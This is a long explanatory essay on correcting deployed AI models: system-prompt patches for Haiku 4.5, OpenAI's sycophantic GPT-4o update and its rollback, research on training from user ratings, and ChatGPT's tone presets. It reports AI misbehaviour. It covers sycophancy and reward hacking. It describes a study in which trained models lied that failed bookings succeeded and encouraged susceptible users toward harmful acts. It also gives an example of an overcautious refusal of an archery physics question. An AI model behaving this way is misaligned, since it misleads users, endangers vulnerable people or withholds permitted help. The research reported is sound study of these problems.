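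The length of Haiku 4.5's system prompt is one likely reason the model sometimes fails to follow it. The latest version is more than twice as long as the first and covers topics ranging from nerve agents to bullet points. If forty of its rules apply to a long answer and the model follows each one 99% of the time, independently, it will follow all forty in only about two answers out of three (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67). These numbers are invented, and real failures are unlikely to be independent, but each added rule is another one the model can break.

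Rules can also conflict. Under the general rule, Haiku 4.5 should neither confirm nor deny events after January 2025, but it should confirm the June 2026 suspension. Anthropic handled this conflict by stating the exception in the notice. Other conflicts depend on how the model interprets a person's situation. An adult who asks about their own medicine should get the standard dose, but someone who mentions emotional distress and asks about medicines that could be used for self-harm should not get the information. A tired person who asks how many sleeping pills are safe could fall under either rule, and the prompt includes no test for deciding which one applies.

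A prompt's influence may fade as a conversation gets longer. In the first two versions, Anthropic wrote that Claude "may forget its instructions over long conversations". The system prompt stays at the beginning while messages accumulate after it, including the model's own answers, which may have set a different pattern. Haiku 4.5 can read 200,000 tokens at once, so even its long prompt makes up only a few per cent of a full context. To counter this, Anthropic can attach a reminder to the end of a user's message, so that the instructions are recent again. The company does not publish how well this works.

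Finally, a prompt corrects only the problems Anthropic foresaw. Anthropic instructs Haiku 4.5 to share the most accurate and up-to-date crisis resources and gives the eating-disorder helpline as an example. The model can follow the example, but it needs search to follow the general instruction, because its weights do not mark which of the other numbers have stopped working. The rule on medicines has a similar gap, since Anthropic instructs the model to answer as it would for an adult if no one has mentioned a child. A parent who asks only "How much ibuprofen for a fever?" may get an adult dose.

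### Users whom the corrections do not reach

Because Anthropic does not apply these updates to its API, a support chatbot that a business builds on Haiku 4.5 gets neither the new helpline nor the rule on children's doses. The business could copy Anthropic's published lines into its own system prompt, but first it has to realise that the model needs them.

Many businesses may be in this position. In 2026 Anthropic retired two older small models, Haiku 3 and Haiku 3.5, and recommended Haiku 4.5 as their replacement, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic listed Haiku 4.5 as active, with no fixed retirement date. Since Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice, customers can expect to use the model until at least the end of January 2027, when its reliable knowledge will be two years old.

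The published history is incomplete even for people who use the Claude apps. It omits the prompts for chats with web search on and, as Willison pointed out, the descriptions of the model's tools. When he later asked Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from its published prompt, its output described additional blocks on memory, search and other features. A model's output about its own instructions is not fully reliable, but this is consistent with Anthropic's statement that other versions exist. The published history can therefore show that some users had a correction by a certain date, but it cannot rule out that others had it earlier.

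A prompt change takes effect quickly for the people it reaches. OpenAI used one as an emergency measure in April 2025, after an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. But a company can still leave this remedy unused. Anthropic went nine months without publishing a change to Haiku 4.5's prompt.

### When retraining replaces a patch

A correction in the system prompt has to stay there as long as the model would make the mistake without it. The sixth version of Haiku 4.5's prompt still states who won the 2024 election, two years after the vote. A model with newer training data may not need such a line, and Willison found an apparent example when he compared two larger models.

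Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 with a reliable knowledge cutoff of May 2025. Its system prompt stated that Trump was the current president. Opus 4.7, released on 16 April with a cutoff of January 2026, did not have that line in its system prompt. Willison explained that without the line, Opus 4.6 would have denied that Trump was president, because its training ended fairly soon after the inauguration and it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. A claim that Trump was president could therefore resemble a falsehood the model had learned to reject. Opus 4.7's training data covered about a year of the new presidency, which would make the true answer much more familiar.

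This is plausible, but the cutoff cannot be the whole explanation. Opus 4.5 had the same reliable cutoff as Opus 4.6, and neither of its published prompts, from November 2025 and January 2026, contained the line. Anthropic also left it out of the prompt for Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. According to Anthropic, the training data for all three models ended in August 2025. Opus 4.6 may have differed in its post-training, or the people who wrote its prompt may have been more cautious. To find out whether retraining made the line unnecessary, someone would have to ask both models the question many times without the line in their prompts.

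Anthropic kept at least one factual correction in the prompt of a model trained on newer data. The eating-disorder helpline had closed by February 2026 at the latest, when the correction appeared in Opus 4.6's prompt. Fable 5.1's prompt includes the same correction, although its training cutoff is June 2026. Web pages that list the closed helpline may outnumber those that report its closure, much as old voting rules outnumber new ones. Fable 5.1 may also give the right number without the correction, and Anthropic may keep the line because it has little downside and a mistake could be serious.

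Habits of style can disappear in one model and return in a later one. The system prompt for Opus 4.6 included an instruction to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Anthropic removed the instruction for Opus 4.7, and Willison presumes this was because the new model no longer had the habit. In September 2026 a longer version appeared in the prompt for Fable 5.1.

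## April 2025: a GPT-4o update trained on users' ratings

A company can correct its model through the system prompt, but users correct models too. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a soup that is safe for a guest with coeliac disease, gets a recipe with barley, and replies that barley contains gluten. That reply can have an effect in up to three places:

1. In the conversation, ChatGPT will probably leave out barley for the rest of the chat.
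2. In memory, the app may save a note that the user cooks for someone with coeliac disease and add it to that user's later chats.
3. In the weights, the reply may have an effect much later, if OpenAI trains a new version on the conversation.

Whether a company trains on a conversation depends partly on the user's settings. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, individual users can opt out of training, but if they then click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. By default, it does not train on business customers' data. Anthropic asks consumers for permission to train on their chats. When a user rates an answer, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. It first removes the link to the user's ID, so it cannot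 later use the rating to fit the model to that person.

If the barley conversation does enter training, engineers mix it with many others and release the resulting checkpoint to everyone. One correction hardly changes the weights, but a large pool of ratings can change them a lot, as OpenAI discovered in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model.

### The update and its withdrawal

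OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was praising them excessively, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

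OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, a process that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, mostly to its personality and helpfulness. Each update changed the model's weights but kept its name. For each one, OpenAI's staff test many small adjustments to the training process separately, combine them in one model and evaluate the result. They expected the April 2025 update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance.

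The last stage of training uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. Some concern whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. In simplified form, the training process adds them up:

total reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is one signal's score for a response, and each w is the weight the developers give that signal. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and trained it on fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

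A small example shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail in combination. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.4 points above a flattering one, while each of two new signals scores the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. Each new signal gets a weight of 0.25, and the primary signal gets the rest. With one new signal, the candid answer still leads:

0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.175

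With both, the flattering answer wins:

0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.05

These numbers are invented. OpenAI has not disclosed the real weights, and the changes to memory and training data may have contributed in some other way. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training before, after collecting them for a couple of years. OpenAI may have done so in some form, since *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, describes such ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models. In that statement, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback.

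### How the update passed its tests

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual offline evaluations, in which a model answers fixed sets of test questions. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide whether to launch a model measured sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Employees called the winning candidate HH. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily.

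OpenAI's A/B tests were a poor check for flattery. They measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and OpenAI had just trained the model on thumbs ratings. If a model has learned to get approval through flattery, a test that measures approval will count the flattery as an improvement.

OpenAI said that some of its expert testers found the model slightly "off" and worried about its tone, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The Times, however, reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and that three employees recalled a Slack channel the team had set up to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the formal test results left out the team's warning. OpenAI's managers chose to rely on favourable metrics over a few people's impressions, which the company later called "the wrong call".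 It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

The rollback did not entirely remove the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which Altman also counted among the updates that had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because an older version would have lost recent gains in mathematics, science and coding. Restoring a checkpoint brings back everything the model had learned by that point, so a company cannot select only the behaviours it wants.

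### From many ratings to one default

A thumbs-up records that an answer pleased someone soon after they read it. The user may not yet have tried the business plan or sent the angry message, so even an honest and careful rater can reward bad advice.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) offers some evidence from more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A language model flagged those with "disempowerment potential", meaning that they might lead the user to a false belief, a value judgement that was not really their own, or an action they would not otherwise endorse. Flagged conversations got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average where the transcript showed that a user had actually adopted a false belief. It was well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, and in those transcripts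 they often expressed regret. Ratings therefore seem to reflect harm mainly when users have noticed it by the time they rate.

The comparison is limited because each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. Companies also do not necessarily train models to produce what users rate highly. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 responses to each of 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers. They then selected responses with a standard Anthropic-style reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting for high scores did not much change the share of disempowering answers.

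When a reward model does contain a slight bias towards agreement, training can turn it into a strong habit. In the idealised version of RLHF, the result for any two responses is:

odds after training = odds before training × e^(Δ/β)

Here Δ is how much higher the reward model scores the agreeable response than the corrective one, and β is how strongly training penalizes moving away from the starting model. Suppose 55% of raters prefer the agreeable response, which corresponds to a Δ of about 0.2, and the starting model gives it 20% of the time. The trained model gives it about 65% of the time with β at 0.1, and 93% with β at 0.05. At the lower β, the 45% of raters who preferred the correction and the many users who never rated anything rarely get it.

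*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that if people comparing answers favour those that accept the user's premise, a reward model can learn the general rule that agreement is good, and further optimisation then increases agreement with false premises too.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences and found that people do not always prefer agreement. Raters often preferred the more validating answer in two older collections, Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, but often preferred the less validating one in a third, Community Alignment. Their preferences also depended heavily on whether the user was right. Raters commonly preferred validation when the user had made a valid factual claim, which is desirable. But a model trained on many such examples may still learn that agreeing with users earns reward, whether or not they are right.

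Sycophancy may not all come from RLHF. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites conflicting findings on whether models show it after pretraining alone. OpenAI itself named users' ratings as a likely contributor to GPT-4o's sycophancy, which is fairly strong evidence, but the company published no experiment that isolated their effect.

### Experiments with simulated and real users

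Five months before the update, researchers had shown that training on user ratings could produce much worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the model held conversations, the simulated users rated them, and training made the well-rated behaviour more likely.

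In one of the four scenarios, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Simulated users gave it poor ratings when it mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave it good ratings when it encouraged them. The model had gone through safety training and behaved well at first, but within a few rounds it learned to encourage them.

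The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible in this way. The model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else proper advice. Training on pooled ratings can therefore produce a policy that treats a small group differently, rather than one default for everybody, without anyone having asked for it. Average scores will barely show this, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed it too.

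Mixing safety examples into the training did little to prevent the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but the trained model sometimes then learned subtler manipulation. The experiments don't show how often real ratings would have such effects, because the users were artificial and some behaved in ways the researchers call unrealistic.

Meta has tested similar training on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages users would react to with a heart emoji. They combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then trained three versions of a larger model that differed only in the weight given to hearts, and compared them in live use on at least a million prompts each.

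| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The last column shows reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the score was supposed to measure. People often give a heart to a friendly farewell, so the aggressive version began saying goodbye when nobody was leaving, sometimes in message after message. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and their tone became more "bubbly".

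The 28% gain also looks smaller in absolute terms, because users give a heart to only about one message in a thousand. The aggressive version earned roughly 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Han and colleagues describe the gain as compatible with "maintaining helpfulness and safety", but both scores fell in their results. They judged the moderate version the better compromise.

Companies have a good reason to train on users' reactions. Paid raters follow researchers' guidelines and may not care about the same things as the people who use the product. Users also keep producing new feedback as their needs and expectations change, so a company that learns from it could notice an outdated norm that it had overlooked in its written guidelines. At Meta, new users whose first-day messages included more hearts were somewhat more likely to still be active in their second week. This is only a correlation,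 but it suggests that hearts contain some information about lasting satisfaction.

### Learning from what users write

A thumb or heart rating doesn't explain the user's reaction, but the user's next message often does. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. They found that users tried again with feedback or clarification in 26.5% of their messages, but expressed praise or satisfaction in only 1.25%.

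The researchers, from Meta and Johns Hopkins University, turned these messages into training data for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one of their two methods, the model rewrites an unsatisfactory answer using the user's follow-up. A reward model discards rewrites that are no better than the original. The researchers then train the model to prefer the remaining rewrites to the original answers, with a summary of that user's preferences in the context.

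Ten people each compared answers at 50 points in real conversations, and the trained model beat the original in 72.6% of comparisons. Training on conversations from 1,268 people produced better results than training on the same amount of data from ten. The filter made an even larger difference, raising the model's gain from 2.5 to 23.4 percentage points in an automated evaluation of how well its answers suited users.

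Filtering can also remove legitimate feedback, because the noise that Jin and colleagues wanted to remove included feedback "misaligned with common expectations", which could be sabotage or just an unusual taste. They reduce this risk by having the reward model take the user's summary into account. The summary also keeps different tastes from being averaged together. Of 5,000 WildChat users they sampled, 60% preferred expert-level answers and 24% preferred answers for beginners, so either default would disappoint many people. The trained model won 62.5% of comparisons on personalisation against ChatGPT's original answers when it had the summary in its context, and 54.6% when it didn't.

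Feedback on plain errors may be easier to use. In a separate experiment, simulated users told the model where a mathematical solution seemed to go wrong, without giving the right answer. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. Programmers give similar feedback in real work, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor already trains its model every few hours on their reactions.

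Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to do without ratings or a reward model altogether. Their method uses the fact that a model can often see what was wrong with an answer once it has read the user's complaint. For each token of the original answer, the method compares two probabilities:

signal = log [ P(token, given the conversation and the follow-up) / P(token, given the conversation alone) ]

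If the user's follow-up makes a token less likely, the signal for that token is negative, and training makes the token less likely in future even without the follow-up. For example, if a user asks for only "yes" or "no", gets a full sentence and complains, the signal is negative for the superfluous words.

The researchers applied this to 14,000 WildChat conversations. Qwen3-8B, an open model, improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares answers, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8 points on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. These are useful gains from data that companies already have, but none of the benchmarks tests whether a model gives in to a user who is wrong. If a model already tends to give in to mistaken complaints, this method could train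 it to give the wrong answer from the start.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) also trained models on the content of users' follow-ups. They found that this helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

Much of the difficulty is deciding how far a correction should apply. The user who pointed out that barley contains gluten was right, and the answer should change for everyone. If the same user had asked for shorter recipes, that should mainly affect their own chats. If they had insisted that barley was gluten-free, the model should have learned nothing from it. A thumbs-down could accompany any of these messages. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) proposes learning selectively from user interactions, with the update depending on the kind of feedback.

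## ChatGPT's default tone, and what happens when it is replaced

In the spring of 2025, just after withdrawing a flattering update to GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote that "a single default can't capture every preference". ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The company promised to let users choose from several default personalities and adjust behaviour they disagreed with, as far as was "safe and feasible". OpenAI has since added such choices, but it has also replaced the default several times, and some users lost a tone they had liked.

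### Reassurance for people who had not asked for it

By early 2026 users were complaining that ChatGPT comforted them when they only wanted information. It told them to "take a breath" or "stop spiraling", or assured them that they were "not broken". Users wrote on Reddit that this made them feel "infantilized", and some cancelled their subscriptions, according to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor*.

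These replies came from GPT-5.2 Instant, the model people used most in ChatGPT. OpenAI announced its successor on 3 March in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), and admitted there that the old model's tone could feel "cringe" and that the model sometimes made unwarranted assumptions about users' intentions or emotions.

OpenAI illustrated the change with both models' answers to the question "why can't i find love in san francisco". GPT-5.2 Instant's answer opened with reassurance that the user wasn't broken, and later added that nothing on its list of reasons made them unlovable. GPT-5.3 Instant's answer left out that opening and went sooner to the city's dating culture. Its reassurance was less prominent and less personal, but it still included a statement that people who struggle there usually have nothing wrong with them, and it ended with the assurance that this was no personal failure.

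The same release made the model less cautious. When a user asked for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot, GPT-5.2 Instant first explained at length that it couldn't help anyone hit a real target, and then offered general physics. GPT-5.3 Instant asked for the bow's draw weight and the arrow's mass and started calculating. In both examples the model has to guess from a short message either the person's state of mind or what they plan to do with the answer.

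Every ChatGPT user got access to the new model on the day of the announcement. Paying users could go back to GPT-5.2 Instant for three months, until 3 June, but those who did went without the other improvements. OpenAI measured 26.8% fewer invented facts than with earlier models on questions in fields such as medicine and law when the new model could search the web. Gizchina's *Beyond Benchmarks* points out that the score on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, fell slightly, from 55.4% to 54.1%.

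### The two mistakes a default can make

Some people who ask a plain question are in distress. Someone in despair and someone who is idly curious may use the same words to ask why they can't find love. If both get the same default tone, it will either leave some people without the care they need or patronise some who don't need it.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the two groups can be. Suppose ChatGPT has 1 million conversations, and in 1% of them the user is in distress. That makes 10,000 people in distress and 990,000 others. A detector, which could be a separate program or simply a habit the model learned in training, decides who gets a reassuring reply. OpenAI could choose among four rules:

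| Rule | Distressed users it recognises | Other users it flags by mistake | Distressed users missed | Other users patronised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reassure everyone | 100% | 100% | 0 | 990,000 |
| Sensitive detector | 90% | 5% | 1,000 | 49,500 |
| Strict detector | 60% | 0.5% | 4,000 | 4,950 |
| Reassure nobody | 0% | 0% | 10,000 | 0 |

About 85% of the people the sensitive detector selects for reassurance (49,500 out of 58,500) are not in distress. Distress is rare in this example, so even a low error rate among people who are not in distress produces more false alarms than correct detections.

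Compared with the strict detector, the sensitive one reaches 3,000 more people in distress and patronises 44,550 more of the others. The exchange rate is:

44,550 / 3,000 ≈ 15

The sensitive detector is the better choice if missing one distressed person is worse than patronising fifteen others. Someone concerned about suicidal users would accept patronising far more than fifteen people to avoid missing one, but someone concerned about cancelled subscriptions might not.

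This assumes that the reassurance works. If "take a breath" also irritates people in distress, a more sensitive detector does little good by reaching more of them. Entrepreneur reports that the phrases did the opposite of calming people down, but its evidence is complaints, and the people who complained may differ from those the phrases were meant for.

OpenAI has two ways to reduce the conflict without giving up on either group. It can improve the detector, for instance with more of the conversation or notes from earlier conversations. It can also change the wording so that a false alarm bothers people less, as in the San Francisco answers. The announcement includes error rates for facts but none for misjudged emotions, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-5.3 Instant is better at recognising distress or just reassures everyone less.

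### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The new model's replies were shorter and drier. One Reddit user, who got a single sentence where GPT-4o would have written a cheerful paragraph, wrote, "I lost my only friend overnight." Others missed a creative partner. The reviewer who collected these reactions in Digital Trends' *‘I lost my only friend’* found GPT-5 fine for work, but would have preferred a tone between its coldness and the older models' excessive enthusiasm.

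Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that paying users would get older models back. OpenAI also made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", adding small touches such as "good question", according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI just made GPT-5 friendlier, but will that stop user complaints?*. That change reached everyone, including people who had welcomed the drier tone. Its effect may have been slight, since the article describes little noticeable difference apart from more emojis.

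On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers preferred its warmth and needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model. It had since used their feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and had added controls for tone. By January, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, and OpenAI wanted to focus on the models most people used.

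The 0.1% figure is less decisive than it looks. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then. If half of them opened it on a given day, 0.1% would be about 400,000 people. The total also includes users on the free plan, who could not choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid for ChatGPT (an invented figure), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. That is still a small minority, and a company has a reasonable case for not maintaining an old model for it indefinitely. But the percentage does not measure how much losing GPT-4o affected the people who wanted it.

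Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could use GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Users kept their conversations with GPT-4o, which some saw as a long friendship, but newer models wrote the next replies. Those models had the earlier text in their context, but their weights were different from those of the model that had helped write it.

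OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to programmers through its API, so people with some technical skill could still use the model outside ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were already building their own versions in the days before the retirement.

OpenAI had cited the improved personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as a reason users no longer needed GPT-4o. It retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than four weeks after GPT-4o, and scheduled GPT-5.2 Instant for retirement in June.

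The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o's style as complacent and people-pleasing. The warmth that users missed was probably closely related to the sycophancy that OpenAI had tried to remove, and a user who enjoys being agreed with may not notice the difference. Users' attachment to the model was therefore not simply a preference that OpenAI should have met.

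### The merger of Chat and Work

A default can also disappear when a company rearranges its product. In autumn 2026 paying ChatGPT users could switch between two modes, Chat and Work, which had separate default models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* describes Chat as a mode for everyday questions and conversation, and Work as an agent for longer tasks, such as researching a topic or making a presentation. On 7 October OpenAI gave Chat a new model, GPT-6, and left the models in Work unchanged, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*.

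In early November, OpenAI announced that it would merge ChatGPT's Chat and Work modes so that people could ask questions and get tasks done without changing tabs (Mangalam, 2026, *OpenAI is merging Chat and Work into one ChatGPT experience*). The change reached a small group of subscribers to Pro, ChatGPT's most expensive personal plan, on 24 November, and more users were due to get it in December.

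TechRadar's *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’* takes its title from a Reddit post by one of the first users, who also complained that casual chats now kept producing offers of help and lists of options. The article quotes several such reactions. The writer, whose own account still had separate Work and Chat modes, asked both "How are you?" Work's reply was two short, polite sentences. Chat's included an emoji, a joke about the week's AI news and a question about how the writer was. One exchange is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the complaints.

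The Reddit user did not explain how they had built the lost personality. If OpenAI carried their settings over, the most likely cause is that those settings now apply to a different model. The same instruction, such as "be playful", can produce banter from one model and only a slightly friendlier businesslike tone from another. Users in the trial could get closer to the old behaviour by picking "Latest" from the model list, which also suggests that the model was responsible. TechRadar could not establish whether that option would last.

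Some of the anger was about money. The merged product has a single usage allowance, so a long task can use up the capacity a subscriber wanted for conversation. Mint's *ChatGPT users may hit limits faster as OpenAI combines Chat and Work* reports an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that most subscribers would not reach their limits more often, though heavy users of both modes might. Conversations with the quicker Instant model remain unlimited, but one user quoted by TechRadar objected that they were paying to ask the best model any question.

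A TechRadar writer struggled to find anyone who had the merged version and liked it. But only a few subscribers had it, and people who are content with a change have less reason to write about it, so this does not show that most people disliked it. The complaints do show that one product had been serving two purposes with two different manners, and that some people had chosen Chat for its manner.

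### What a personality preset changes

OpenAI mainly handles differences in taste by letting users choose a personality. Besides Default, there are six: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Users pick one in the settings, and it applies to all their chats, including existing ones. In December 2025 OpenAI added four finer settings, including warmth and enthusiasm, that work on top of the chosen personality. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* found that these settings changed the replies at once.

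The presets differ in how much reassurance they give, so they are relevant to the complaints about it. In one of OpenAI's sample questions, someone whose message has gone unanswered for an hour asks whether they are overthinking it. The Default reply begins, "It's totally normal to start spiraling a bit". The Efficient reply offers no comfort and reads, "You are assuming intent from silence." A user who finds sympathy patronising can choose Efficient without changing the default for others.

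A preset does not change ChatGPT's abilities or its safety rules. If a user who has chosen Friendly asks for code or a draft email, the result should follow the request rather than the preset. A preference for a serious tone can also override a playful preset, whether it appears in a saved memory, a custom instruction or the conversation.

Style and content are hard to keep apart, although OpenAI describes the presets as guiding only how ChatGPT communicates. Another sample question is whether one could teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket. ChatGPT answers "Possible but limited" with the Efficient preset and "not really" with Candid. The same difference in emphasis could affect someone's decision about whether to put their savings into a café.

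The presets are also less separate than they appear in the menu, because they share one set of weights. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a seventh personality, Nerdy, changed the language ChatGPT used with people who had never selected it. Nerdy's system prompt called for playful language, and OpenAI had also trained its models to write well in that style. The reward signal for this training turned out to favour metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, it scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem.

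Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Per response, that is about 78 times the rate elsewhere:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI had applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but reinforcement learning changes weights that every preset uses, so the habit spread. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers produced with or without the prompt. OpenAI then included some of the model's outputs, including ones that mentioned goblins, in the examples for later training, which strengthened the habit further.

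OpenAI retired the Nerdy preset in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never offered Nerdy. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding tool, Codex. Some of Nerdy's vocabulary therefore still reached other users after the people who liked the preset had lost it.

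### The case for a common default and the case for choice

The goblins are a good argument for having only one configuration to test. Default, six other personalities and four finer settings make 7 × 3⁴ = 567 combinations, assuming each setting has three levels, before any custom instructions or memories. A company cannot examine all of them closely, and a habit that begins in one can turn up in the rest. Goblins are harmless, but rewarding bluntness in one preset might spread a worse habit.

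A single default is easier to test, but the tests may not measure the right thing. The April 2025 update was a single default that passed OpenAI's checks, and its faults reached the whole public within two days. Offering more presets would not have prevented this, since every preset depends on the same weights. Keeping an older model available for a time, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2 Instant, would be safer because users could switch back if the new model were worse for them.

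Equal treatment is another reason for a common default. Two people who ask about the same medicine should get the same facts and warnings, whether or not they know that ChatGPT has a settings menu. This argument is convincing for facts and safety rules, which OpenAI's presets are not supposed to change, but it is weaker for tone, because the same manner does not suit everyone equally. OpenAI concedes that ChatGPT's style in Japanese and Korean can sound stilted or too literal, so speakers of those languages get a worse version of the common default.

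Supporters of choice can also point out that a default is never neutral. OpenAI decides how sympathetic ChatGPT should be, and within a year it moved the default from flattering to dry to comforting and partly back again. Each time, it responded to one group's complaints by changing the product for everyone. A menu of tones lets users choose a different one without having to persuade OpenAI to change the default. But it helps only those who find it, so the company still has to choose a sensible default for everyone else.

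The hardest objection to more choice is that vulnerable users, such as people who are lonely or losing touch with reality, may prefer a model that agrees with them and may be the least able to judge how it affects them. OpenAI takes a middle position. It wants to treat "adults like adults" within safeguards, and in most countries it has introduced software that estimates whether a user is under 18. Like other detectors, this software makes errors, and an adult it misclassifies as a teenager will lose some of the freedom that OpenAI has promised to adults.

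Suppose, in the invented example from earlier, that OpenAI uses the sensitive detector and 40% of users, distressed or not, choose a preset that leaves out reassurance. The number of people patronised falls from 49,500 to 29,700, and the number of distressed people who get a reassuring reply falls from 9,000 to 5,400. Whether the 3,600 who no longer get one have lost anything depends on whether a choice they made on an ordinary day should still count on a very bad one. For a matter of tone it probably should, since they know better than OpenAI what irritates them. If someone's life may be in danger, the safety rules should take precedence over the preset, but ChatGPT can apply them only if it recognises the danger from what the person writes.

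## PRISM-X: one model for everyone against models fitted to each person

With presets, a user picks one of seven styles. A company could instead fit the model to each person's own ratings, so that users don't have to find a menu or describe their preferences. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this with 530 people. They compared a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings with one that also learned who gave each rating, and participants liked the two almost equally. This is surprising because, in theory, pooled training can serve a large minority very badly.

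### How pooled ratings produce a single answer

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give the example of a subjective question to which 51% of people prefer answer A and 49% prefer answer B. A standard reward model receives no information about who made each choice, so it can do no better than reproduce these percentages. In the usual formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, this takes only a small gap Δ between the scores of A and B:

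Δ = ln(0.51 / 0.49) ≈ 0.04

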